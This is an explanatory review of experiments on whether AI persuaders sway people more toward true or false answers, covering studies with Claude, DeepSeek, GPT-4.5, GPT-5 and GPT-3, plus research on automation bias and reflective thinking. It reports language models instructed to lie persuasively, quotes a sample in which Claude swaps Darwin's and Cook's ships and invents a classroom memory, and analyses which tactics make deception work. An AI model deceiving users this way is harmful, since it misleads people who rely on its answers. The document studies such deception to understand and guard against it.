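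The main study used 54 questions of three kinds. Some were trivia, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Some offered a real answer and an invented one, such as whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked a written language. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Quiz takers knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", whereas participants in the bunking experiments were not told beforehand that the AI would argue for one side.

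Claude's instructions allowed it to lie. One quiz taker was unsure whether Darwin had sailed on the *Beagle*. Claude replied that Darwin's ship was the *Endeavour* and Captain Cook's was the *Beagle*, which is the wrong way round. It added that it remembered studying this in history class.

### What people already knew

When Claude argued for the right answer, people gave that answer 88.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.7 per cent when it argued for a wrong answer. This gap of 43 percentage points overstates the truth advantage of argument, because people who worked alone already got 70.2 per cent of the questions right, which accounts for most of the gap.

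These compliance rates have another flaw. The forecasting questions had no known answer at the time, so Liu and colleagues treated the continuation of a recent trend as the "right" answer, but four of the 18 trends did not continue. Accuracy is a better measure because the researchers scored it after the events happened.

Accuracy was 82.4 per cent when Claude argued for the right answer, 12.2 points higher than when people worked alone. It was 55.1 per cent when Claude argued for the wrong answer, 15.1 points lower than when people worked alone. The truth advantage, which is the gain minus the loss, is therefore −2.9 points. Judging by the spread of the scores, the margin of error is 6 to 7 points either way, so chance could easily explain the difference.

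### One result on three scales

Comparing changes in percentage points may understate the effect of truthful persuasion. If 70 people in 100 would be right anyway, a truthful persuader can improve only the other 30 answers, while a deceptive one can spoil 70. As a share of the answers it could change, Claude's truthful persuasion was nearly twice as effective as its deceptive persuasion. It corrected 41 per cent of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2 of 29.8) and spoiled 22 per cent of those that would have been right (15.1 of 70.2).

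A third scale uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. On this scale, doubling the odds always adds 0.69, whether they rise from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20. Claude raised the log-odds of the average score by 0.69 when truthful and lowered them by 0.65 when deceptive, so the two effects were nearly equal in size.

The table shows how far each persuader moved people towards the answer it argued for. In the DeepSeek study, people's accuracy without help was 75.3 per cent. DeepSeek raised it to 83.6 per cent when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 57.8 per cent when it argued for incorrect ones.

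| Persuader | Side | Points | Share of room | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | True | 12.2 | 41% | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | False | 15.1 | 22% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek v3 | True | 8.3 | 34% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek v3 | False | 17.5 | 23% | 0.80 |
| Paid humans | True | 7.8 | 26% | 0.41 |
| Paid humans | False | 7.8 | 11% | 0.35 |

Percentage points are the right scale for measuring consequences, such as how much harm a deceptive chatbot does, because they show how many answers changed. But using them to measure persuasive strength assumes that raising a group from 86 to 98 per cent is no harder than raising it from 50 to 62.

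The share of room is a fair measure only if everyone who would have answered differently is equally open to persuasion. This is doubtful, because the people who would have been right include those who know the answer. Suppose each person either knows the answer or guesses with an even chance of being right. If 29.8 in 100 guess wrong, another 29.8 should guess right, which leaves 40.4 who know. If Claude could sway only the guessers, its truthful arguments won over 41 per cent of those who would have guessed wrong, and its deceptive arguments won over 51 per cent of those who would have guessed right. On this assumption, truthful arguments won a larger share of room only because so many people already knew the answer.

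Log-odds treat the conversation as a piece of evidence with a fixed strength, as Bayes' rule does. If everyone had started with a 70.2 per cent chance of being right, and the conversation had exactly doubled or halved the odds, accuracy would have moved to 82.5 or 54.1 per cent. Claude's results were very close to this. A persuader with these results is equally strong on both sides in log-odds, but would look almost 4 points better at deceiving when measured in percentage points. However, people start with very different chances of being right, and a log-odds calculation from the group average ignores this.

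When people working alone get half the questions right, all three scales give the same answer about which side did better. The further this baseline is from 50 per cent, the more the answer depends on which assumption one accepts. Claude's truth advantage is negative, positive or roughly zero depending on the scale, and further analysis of the same averages cannot show which is correct.

DeepSeek did better with false answers in points and log-odds, but better with true ones as a share of the available room. Its 9-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce. But the questions changed along with the model, with finance and conspiracy theories replacing the forecasts. Half of the twelve conspiracy claims were true, including that the CIA had tested LSD on unwitting citizens, so DeepSeek sometimes had to argue that a conspiracy was real when defending the true answer.

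The same difficulty affects an older result. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had nearly 1,200 Americans rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing feedback from GPT-3, an early language model. For news headlines, deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones did. But if people's initial ratings tended to lean towards the correct answer, deceptive explanations could move them further than honest ones could.

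### Easy questions and forecasts

The result depends on the choice of questions as well as the choice of scale. In a preplanned check, Liu and colleagues dropped the twelve questions that more than 90 per cent of people got right alone. On the remaining 42, Claude added 15.3 points when truthful and removed 10.9 when deceptive, so truth had an advantage even when measured in points.

If every question carried equal weight, these figures imply that on the twelve easy questions Claude raised accuracy by only about 1 point when truthful but lowered it by about 30 when deceptive. The gain was small because more than nine in ten people got these questions right on their own, which left little room to improve. The large loss is more surprising, because with so few wrong answers, not many of the right ones can have been lucky guesses. Claude must have talked a good number of people out of something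 they knew, at least while they were answering.

If the aim is to study questions with known answers, it makes sense to leave out the forecasts instead. Claude then raised people's accuracy by about 14 points when truthful and lowered it by about 19 when deceptive, so the advantage for falsehood in points was larger than before. But people working alone must have got about 80 per cent of these questions right, and from that baseline the log-odds changes are roughly 1.4 for truth and just under 1 for falsehood. Measured in log-odds, then, dropping the forecasts strengthens the case for truth.

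### Persuaders who were paid to win

People argue badly when they have no reason to try, so a comparison with unmotivated humans would exaggerate the AI's advantage. Liu and colleagues offered a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee, to the 50 most persuasive of their 354 human persuaders. The humans still had about half of Claude's effect, raising accuracy by 7.8 points when they argued for right answers and lowering it by 7.8 when they argued for wrong ones.

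Claude seems to have been more persuasive than the humans in general, rather than especially good at deception. Its lead over them was 4.4 points when arguing for true answers and 7.3 when arguing for false ones, but in log-odds the leads were nearly equal, at 0.28 and 0.30. DeepSeek significantly outperformed the humans only when arguing for wrong answers, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the high baseline may partly explain this.

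A one-in-seven chance of £10 is a fairly weak incentive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) offered prizes of up to £1,000 and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but AI still shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than they did. AI lost its lead over debaters who had received further coaching only when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. The experiment concerned political attitudes, so it can't measure a truth advantage, but it suggests that much of AI's strength comes from how much information it can produce in a short time.

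Writing more may have helped Claude in the quiz too, where it wrote about 70 words per question and the humans wrote 14. But compliance had its clearest statistical link with confident wording. Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely", than the humans did, and people complied more with persuaders who used them often. Claude's greater use of maximizers accounted for about 1.5 points of its roughly 8-point lead over humans in compliance.

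Nobody assigned persuaders to sound more or less certain, so maximizers such as "definitely" may accompany something else that persuades people. DeepSeek used them more than Claude and was less persuasive overall. If confident wording does persuade, it is a symmetric weapon in Alexander's sense, because a liar can use it as easily as an honest adviser can.

### Deception becomes less effective with practice

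When Claude argued for wrong answers, compliance fell over the course of the quiz by 1.6 percentage points per question, or about 14 points between the first question and the tenth. The drop for right answers was less than half a point per question, which could be chance. The pattern was much the same for DeepSeek, while compliance with human persuaders hardly changed.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers noticed when Claude was wrong. Some people remained at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. After this happened, compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. When the persuader was human, compliance barely changed, from 60.0 to 59.1 per cent. This difference makes it less likely that the drop for Claude merely reflects better-informed people being harder to persuade.

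One might expect someone who catches an adviser lying to discount everything the adviser writes from then on. Claude's influence on accuracy was almost as large for right answers as for wrong ones, so a general loss of trust should have reduced compliance with both by similar amounts. Because compliance fell mainly for wrong answers, people may instead have started to check each claim against what they knew. If so, truth gains an advantage over a series of conversations that it lacks in a single one. (Whether people can learn this without being told which answers were right is a separate matter.)

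It is less clear why compliance did not also decline with human liars. About half of the people paired with a human thought they were talking to an AI, and their compliance did not decline either, so that belief probably doesn't explain the difference. Claude's messages contained more repeated rhetorical patterns, about five per conversation compared with three for humans, and people may have come to recognise them as sales technique.

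### Starting from a coin toss

Liu and colleagues recommend that future studies use questions that about half of people get right. Carro and colleagues did this in the part of their 2026 study where each participant heard from only one adviser. Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model than Liu and colleagues used, argued for either a true or a false statement about a technical subject, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The 80 participants could question the model before they answered again.

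Accuracy fell from 51.25 per cent before the conversation to 48.75 per cent after it. Eighteen people switched from the true statement to the false one, and sixteen switched the other way. If about half of the participants began by disagreeing with Claude, more than four in five of those switched to its side. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 per cent.

The baseline is so close to 50 per cent that the choice of scale no longer matters, and the result shows no sign of a truth advantage. But the study is far too small to rule one out. If Claude argued for each side equally often, the data are compatible with an advantage of more than 20 points for truth, or an even larger one for falsehood.

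The design of an experiment can also favour truth. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), some earlier work with AI advisers found that truth did better, but in a set-up that strictly favoured it. A fair test needs a persuader that is equally free to argue for either answer and listeners who favour neither at the start.

Jones and colleagues came close to this by choosing questions on which each person confidently disagreed with the persuader and was equally likely to be right or wrong. Their AI won agreement 78 per cent of the time when it argued for true answers and 63 per cent when it argued for false ones, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who were unsure, however, the same researchers had found little or no truth advantage.

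## Does knowing the subject, or the AI's record, protect people from false arguments?

A listener might resist a false argument because she knows something that contradicts it, or because she has already caught the speaker in errors. Jones and colleagues tested both kinds of protection in four experiments. Participants first answered the researchers' 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 per cent (a pure guess) to 100 per cent. One question was whether a bathtub that is full to the brim, with a block of ice floating in it, will overflow when the ice melts. (It won't, because floating ice already displaces as much water as it will become.)

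Each person then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again. The advisor was usually a language model that was told to persuade the person of an assigned answer and allowed to lie. Participants read only that it might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's own answer.

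The first three experiments used GPT-4.5 and included 123, 128 and 420 psychology students from one American university. The fourth used GPT-5 and human persuaders to advise 263 American adults recruited online. The results below come from conversations where the advisor and the person initially disagreed, so the compliance rate is the share of people who switched to the advisor's answer.

### Confident people and unsure people

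In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question the person had been very unsure of, with average confidence at 21 per cent. GPT-4.5 persuaded 82 per cent of people when its answer was false and 76 per cent when it was true. This comparison was planned, and chance could explain the difference. Measured by the shift in people's confidence, the result is compatible with anything from a 20-point advantage for falsehood to a 5-point advantage for truth.

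In an unplanned comparison, the second experiment also found no truth advantage among unsure people. But nearly nine in ten people switched, which left little room for a difference.

These results are surprising because a short explanation can show why the answers to many of the questions are correct. One question was a version of the Wason card problem, which groups solve far more often than individuals do. But nobody in those groups was told to defend a wrong answer. A person who half understands a problem may recognise the right explanation when the alternative is someone's honest mistake, but miss it when the alternative is a fluent argument designed to mislead.

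For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues chose questions on which people were about 90 per cent confident, and this time their planned test found a truth advantage. Human persuaders persuaded 65 per cent of people when arguing for the truth and 33 per cent when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5's gap, the 78 against 63 per cent mentioned earlier, was smaller and not quite significant (p = 0.06). The planned comparison of the two gaps found no reliable difference, so these results don't establish that truth helps human persuaders more than AI.

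The human advantage came mostly from cases where persuaders had to argue against their own earlier answers. They then succeeded 74 per cent of the time for true answers and 26 per cent for false ones, compared with 56 and 43 per cent when they argued for their own answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to make a good case for something they believe is false. The 26 per cent rate may also be low because, in those cases, the persuader and the listener had both originally got the question right. Such questions were probably easier, so the listener may have had better reasons for her answer.

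To see how confidence matters, the researchers pooled 677 conversations with AI in which the truth of the AI's answer did not depend on its earlier record. The table shows the share of people who would switch, according to their statistical model.

| Starting point | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Person is wrong, AI argues for the truth | 83% | 77% |
| Person is right, AI argues for the falsehood | 82% | 60% |
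| Truth advantage | 1 point | 17 points |

This analysis was exploratory, but the link with confidence was fairly strong (p = 0.003) and remained when the researchers excluded the few conversations in which the AI gave up its position.

### What the listener already knows

Nearly all of the truth advantage comes from people who were confident and right. As confidence rises from 50 to 90 per cent, people who are right become 22 points harder to persuade, while people who are wrong become only 6 points harder.

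The gap seems to depend on what the listener already knows, because if false arguments sounded worse than true ones, unsure people should have noticed too. In the bathtub problem, someone with no idea about the answer might accept that melting ice adds water to the tub as readily as the explanation about displacement, but someone who remembers why floating ice doesn't raise the water level when it melts can see what the first argument leaves out.

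The AI argued against each person's own answer, so its true arguments always went to people who were wrong and its false arguments to people who were right. The 17 points therefore measure how much harder it is to argue people out of a confident true belief than a confident false one. They do not show how the same person would respond to a true argument and a false one.

The protection is far from complete, since the AI still persuaded 60 per cent of people who were right and 90 per cent confident. Suppose some of these people know exactly why their answer is right and never switch, while the rest are as easy to persuade as people who are confidently wrong. The people who never switch would then have to make up about 22 per cent of the group for the AI to persuade 60 per cent overall. So most of the group may have had little more than a strong hunch that happened to be correct.

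People who reported more study of physics, logic or probability were more confident and more often right, but they were not detectably better at resisting the AI. People who liked effortful thinking did tend to resist it better. Few participants had advanced training, and a physics course does not necessarily cover the point that a particular question tests.

Prior beliefs can also make people more likely to believe a false argument. On a few questions, the AI was more persuasive when arguing for the false answer. One was whether the repeating decimal 0.999… equals 1. It does, but most people's experience with numbers suggests that different strings of digits stand for different quantities.

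### Bare hints and full arguments

If knowledge alone made true beliefs firmer, they should also hold up better against a bare assertion. To test this, the third experiment gave about half the participants a hint instead of a conversation. The hint was a single message stating that a particular answer was correct. True hints showed no sign of an advantage over false ones. Among people who did not learn the right answers along the way, true hints persuaded 25 per cent and false hints 32 per cent in the first four rounds, even though average confidence was close to 90 per cent.

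In the same rounds, full conversations persuaded 81 per cent when the AI argued for the truth and 48 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. Compared with a hint, argument added 56 percentage points for true answers and 16 for false ones.

This is evidence that argument contributes to the truth advantage. A bare hint gives someone who is confident but wrong no reason to doubt her answer, while an explanation can show her the mistake. If she is confident and right, an explanation may show her a flaw in the AI's reasoning, but a bare hint gives her nothing to check. The truth advantage probably depends on both knowledge and argument, which would explain why neither hints to confident people nor arguments to unsure people produced one.

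The comparison between hints and conversations was exploratory, and it is weakened by the fact that each participant heard either four true answers or four false ones in those rounds, so the AI's record also differed between the groups. The first conversation alone avoids this problem, but the gap there was only 65 to 59 per cent, which could easily be chance.

Explanations also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the AI gave only its answer, people agreed with 62.5 per cent of its correct answers and recovered from 27.5 per cent of its wrong ones. When it also gave an explanation, these figures rose to 89.2 and 47.5 per cent.

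Explanations reduced the harm from wrong answers in the LSAT experiment, but GPT-4.5's false arguments persuaded more people than false hints did, possibly because GPT-4.5 could reply to objections and had been told to win. LSAT questions also tend to contain most of what a reader needs to check the reasoning, which is rarely true of disputed factual claims.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

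Whether expertise protects people is better tested on radiologists than on students with only a hunch about bathtubs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

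| Experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When given a wrong suggestion, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the right answer, but they still did so less than half the time. The suggestions were ratings with no argument attached, so the study does not show whether a persuasive explanation would have made the radiologists more or less accurate.

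Training in how AI works does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, some of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, these doctors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

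Both medical studies measured how much harm wrong advice does, but neither measured a truth advantage. That would require comparing how much correct advice and wrong advice each changed the judgments of doctors who initially disagreed with it.

### Learning from the AI's record

Someone who lacks the knowledge to judge an argument can still judge the speaker by their record. Jones and colleagues expected people to do this to some extent even if nobody told them the right answers, but the prediction failed in a planned test in the second experiment. In the last conversation, people switched to the AI's answer 90 per cent of the time if the AI had been right in all four earlier conversations and 89 per cent if it had been wrong in all four.

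The third experiment repeated the test with questions people had answered correctly and with great confidence. Without feedback, 48 per cent followed the always-wrong AI and 38 per cent followed the always-right one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants did notice a difference between the AIs. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the always-wrong AI persuaded only 53 per cent of those who disagreed with it, compared with 83 per cent for the always-right AI. Afterwards, participants estimated that the always-wrong AI had made more errors. Yet they resisted some of its false answers and then trusted it again on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

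The study's design made this conclusion unusually hard to reach. For the first four questions, the researchers chose two that the person had answered confidently and correctly, and two that she had answered confidently but wrongly. An always-right AI would disagree with her two wrong answers and an always-wrong AI with her two right ones, so either AI would agree with her twice and disagree twice. If she judged the AI only by her own answers, she would therefore have seen the same record in either group.

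Outside the experiment, people's confident beliefs are presumably right more than half the time, at least about familiar subjects. A chatbot that was always wrong would then contradict those beliefs more often than an honest one would, and people could learn to distrust it. This may be why false answers became less persuasive from one question to the next in the earlier quiz with Claude.

Feedback helped considerably. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, the share who followed the AI in the last one depended on its record:

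| Experiment | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: person unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Third: person confident and right | 67% | not tested | 21% |

In both experiments, the comparison between the always-right and always-wrong groups was planned in advance, and the groups differed. Yet 61 per cent of unsure people followed an advisor they had just seen give four wrong answers in a row. These people rated its reliability only 2.5 out of 7. They thought its mistakes were about as likely to be honest errors as deliberate deception, although the AI had been instructed to mislead them.

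The feedback seems to have taught people how much to rely on the source, without making them much better at judging its arguments. A good record also made people more likely to follow bare hints: 25 per cent did so when the source had always been right, compared with 6 per cent when it had always been wrong.

Distrust of this kind can even reduce the advantage that true answers have over false ones. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, this advantage, measured by the shift in confidence, was 28 points lower for the always-wrong AI than for the always-right one. They had predicted a larger advantage for an unreliable advisor because they expected people to think harder about its advice. People who have learned that an advisor is always wrong have good reason to reject its next answer, but in this experiment that answer was true half the time. The groups had only about 40 people each,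 so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

An AI that is sometimes right gives people more reason to judge each answer separately. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people consult a chatbot while solving puzzles similar to the bat-and-ball problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In their third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned money for each correct answer and learned straight away whether each answer was right.

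Among those who consulted the chatbot, the group given money and feedback rejected 42 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the group given neither. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, 92 per cent compared with 88 per cent, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they still followed most of the wrong answers. The experiment also can't separate the effect of feedback from that of money, which may have led people to work through the puzzles more carefully.

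An AI does not seem to need a good record before people trust it. In the first conversation of Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50 per cent for human persuaders. In a planned test, GPT-5's persuasion rate did not reliably increase after four correct answers, although an exploratory comparison that allowed for how often the AI had been right showed a rise from 74 to 90 per cent. A deceptive chatbot may therefore start with most of the trust it needs to persuade people.

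### Questions people ask because they do not know the answer

People often turn to a chatbot because they are unsure of something. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations. A summary from the United Nations University, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, puts practical guidance at about 29 per cent and seeking information at 24 per cent, so these two account for about half.

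If the results from the four experiments carry over, a false answer should persuade about as well as a true one in many of these conversations, whether the chatbot gave it by mistake or because someone had instructed it to. Being confident and right would protect people in few cases. Participants gave only 21 per cent of their initial answers with confidence of 90 per cent or more, and 45 per cent of those were wrong, so about 12 per cent of all initial answers were both confident and right.

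The true share in everyday life could be higher. Jones and colleagues deliberately chose questions that people tend to get wrong, paid nothing for accuracy and used topics that few people care about. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine might check the answer elsewhere, which participants had agreed not to do. It is also possible that the truth advantage they found arose because an AI argues better for its default answer, the one it would give if nobody told it what to argue. The true answer is usually the default. If this explanation is right, truth would lose the advantage on any subject where the AI's default answer is wrong.

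How much people can learn from an AI's record will also vary by subject. A programmer who follows bad advice may find out within a minute, when the code fails to run. Someone who gets a false answer about a historical event may never find out, and someone who takes bad career advice may not be able to tell, even years later, whether the advice was to blame.

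## Does careful thinking make people harder to mislead?

Few people know enough about a subject to catch an AI's errors, but anyone can stop and think before believing what it says. Doing so would favour truth only if it made people doubt false claims more than true ones. If it made them doubt all claims equally, they would be misled less often but would also reject more true claims.

Truth discernment, the gap between a person's average belief in true claims and in false ones, separates these two effects. Suppose Anna and Ben rate their belief in news headlines from 0 to 100, and both give the true ones an average of 70 and the false ones 40, so each has a discernment of 30. Both then take a course on fake news. Afterwards Anna rates true headlines at 70 and false ones at 20, while Ben rates them at 50 and 20. Anna's discernment has risen to 50, but Ben's is still 30 because he has become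 equally more sceptical of true and false headlines. A study that used only false headlines would find the course equally successful for both.

When people answer "true" or "false" instead of giving a rating, researchers often use signal detection theory to separate discrimination (how well people tell true headlines from false ones) from response bias (how readily they call any headline true).

The usual measure of analytic thinking is the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. One puzzle asks how long a patch of lily pads took to cover half a lake, if it doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover the whole lake. Many people think of 24, but the answer is 47, because the patch doubles on the last day. People who score well have presumably checked their first answer, although some may just be better at arithmetic.

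### Reasoning as a check or as a defence

Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, gave this test to 3,446 people across two studies and asked them to judge the accuracy of real and fake news headlines. High scorers rated fake headlines as less accurate and were better at telling them from real ones, even when the headlines suited their politics. If people reasoned mainly to defend their own side, the best reasoners should have been the most willing to believe fake news that favoured it. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for fake news mostly because they don't think enough.

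The legal scholar Dan Kahan has defended nearly the opposite view. One person's opinion about gun laws has almost no effect on the laws, but she can lose friends if she holds the wrong one. It may therefore be in her interest to use her intelligence to defend what her group believes, and more intelligent people should be better at this.

Kahan and colleagues (2017) tested the idea on 1,111 Americans in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. Some of them saw invented results from a trial of a skin cream:

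| Patients | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Only 75 per cent of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't. The cream can still seem to work at first glance, because the largest number in the table, 223, is the number of users who improved. People who were good with numbers got the right answer more often. Other participants saw the same kind of table, but about crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. Being good with numbers helped with this table mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics. As a result, numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed about the data more than less numerate ones did.

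People may do the division only when they dislike the answer they see at first glance. They would then be biased about when to think, but thinking would still lead them to the right answer. The experiment therefore gives less reason to distrust reflection than it may seem to, because the skilled partisans disagreed more without becoming worse at reading the table.

The result has also been hard to replicate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond “fake news”*, used hyperpartisan headlines, which give slanted accounts of real events and so should be easier for a clever partisan to rationalise than pure invention. Analytic thinkers were better at telling true headlines from false and hyperpartisan ones in most of their comparisons,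 and were not worse in any.

### Giving people less time

People with high test scores also tend to know more, so the scores can't show that thinking itself makes people more accurate. Experiments that change how long people think are better evidence. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had people judge headlines within seconds while also holding a pattern in memory, then judge them again with no time limit. The extra thought made people believe false headlines less but hardly affected their belief in true ones, whichever party the headlines favoured. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents*, a 2026 paper, draws the same conclusion from earlier research on brief deliberation.

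Another experiment, *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, measured people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones separately from their overall tendency to call headlines true. Time pressure made them worse at telling the two apart without changing that tendency. If thinking only made people more sceptical, hurrying them should have made them more willing to call headlines true. The two experiments differ on whether extra time also makes people a little more doubtful overall, but in both it improved discernment.

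### Better at spotting falsehoods, and more partisan

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled 256,337 judgments that 11,561 people made in 31 American experiments. People correctly classified about 68 per cent of headlines as true or false. Those who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test were clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones, and were also somewhat more inclined to call any headline false. Years of formal education made no clear difference to how well people told them apart.

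People were readier to accept headlines that suited their political side, but they were not detectably better or worse at telling which of those headlines were true. This favouritism was stronger among analytic thinkers, as Kahan would predict. An earlier signal detection study by Batailler and colleagues did not find this difference, so it may be small or depend on the headlines used.

Both sides of the dispute could therefore be partly right. The table uses invented figures to show how. Each entry is the share of headlines that a reader accepts as true.

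| Headlines | Less reflective reader | More reflective reader |
|---|---|---|
| True, suits her side | 65% | 75% |
| False, suits her side | 45% | 35% |
| True, suits the other side | 60% | 63% |
| False, suits the other side | 40% | 23% |

The more reflective reader favours her own side by 12 points, compared with 5 for the less reflective reader. But her discernment is 40 points, compared with 20, and she believes fewer false headlines of both kinds. Two such readers from opposite parties would disagree more than two less reflective ones, although both would be closer to the truth.

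Careful thinking doesn't seem to cure myside bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing views. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) measured 15 traits and asked people to judge claims about politics or COVID-19 vaccines. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection and open-minded thinking were better at telling true claims from false ones. Myside bias explained much of the difference in who believed false claims, but none of the 15 traits reliably predicted who had it. According to a 2026 review, *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, myside bias predicts who believes false health claims better than reflection or numeracy does.

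However, myside bias, like unequal responses to corrections, could come from strong prior beliefs rather than a defence of identity, as Hubeny and colleagues note.

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, where people may be unusually good at telling true news from false. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found higher discernment there than in the rest of the world.

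### When the AI supplies the reasons

A headline states a claim without giving reasons for it, so a reader who stops to think has to draw on her own knowledge. An AI persuader also gives reasons, which it may have invented. When the claim is false, thinking carefully about those reasons could expose their flaws, but it could also lead the reader to accept the claim.

In an experiment by Danry and colleagues, GPT-3 gave people honest or deceptive feedback on headlines and trivia. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025) reports the headline part, in which 589 people each rated 20 headlines on a five-point scale before and after seeing the AI's verdict. About half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, and the other also saw an explanation.

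Labelling false headlines "true" without explanation raised belief in them by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. Labelling true headlines "false" without explanation lowered belief in them by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Most of the effect came from the label alone, but deceptive explanations made it considerably larger.

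Danry and colleagues gave participants three puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test and found no clear evidence that high scorers were better protected from deceptive feedback. The estimates suggested some protection for true headlines and were mixed for false ones, but all of them could be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Reflective people might also have started and ended with more accurate ratings, even if the AI moved them as far as everyone else.

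Danry and colleagues suggest that people may have deferred to the AI instead of reflecting, or may have been unable to evaluate new information in the explanations. The second suggestion fits the headline research well. Reflective readers are good at noticing that a headline is implausible, but an explanation can make an implausible headline seem plausible.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suspect that overconfidence was the cause. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation might have made them feel well informed.

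### Flawed logic and false premises

The quality of the reasoning did matter when the AI defended false headlines. Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically valid if it would, if true, support the AI's verdict. For example, the AI defended a false headline that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". Its explanation, that the organisation was planning a bus tour, was invalid because a bus tour would not show that the headline was true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after invalid deceptive explanations than after valid ones. When the AI attacked true headlines, invalid explanations were not detectably weaker than valid ones.

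This is encouraging for people who, like Danry and colleagues, want schools to teach logic, but the evidence is fairly weak because each of the 28 headlines had only one deceptive explanation. The valid and invalid explanations therefore belonged to different headlines, and those with invalid explanations may have been harder to believe regardless of the explanation.

Thinking logically also protects people only from bad inferences, not from false premises. One true headline reported that rats had besieged a New York restaurant, eaten its avocados and attacked the staff. The AI called it false, explaining that the story came from a British tabloid that cited unnamed managers, and that no reliable outlet had reported it. The inference is reasonable but the premise is false, so a reader who checked only the reasoning would find nothing wrong.

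Danry and colleagues also had GPT-4 estimate how much the public would think each explanation supported the verdict, and how believable its premises were. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive when they seemed to support the verdict, but the believability of their premises made no detectable difference. People may be better at judging whether a reason supports a conclusion than whether the reason is true. Newer models reason better than GPT-3, so they should produce fewer invalid arguments, and a reader who checks only the logic will notice their deceptions less often.

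When people rated trivia instead of headlines, deceptive explanations swayed them no more than a verdict alone. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need less convincing when little is at stake. But at least one example in the 2024 paper has its answer reversed. It labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. Errors like this could blur the difference between honest and deceptive feedback, so the trivia result deserves less weight.

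### Resisting an AI and telling when it is wrong

Jones and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence that people who like thinking are harder for an AI to persuade. In the first three experiments, a questionnaire measured ten traits, including need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thought. For each standard deviation increase in this trait, the AI won 3.9 percentage points less agreement and shifted people's confidence by 3.6 points less. After a correction for testing all ten traits, only the effect on confidence was clearly significant.

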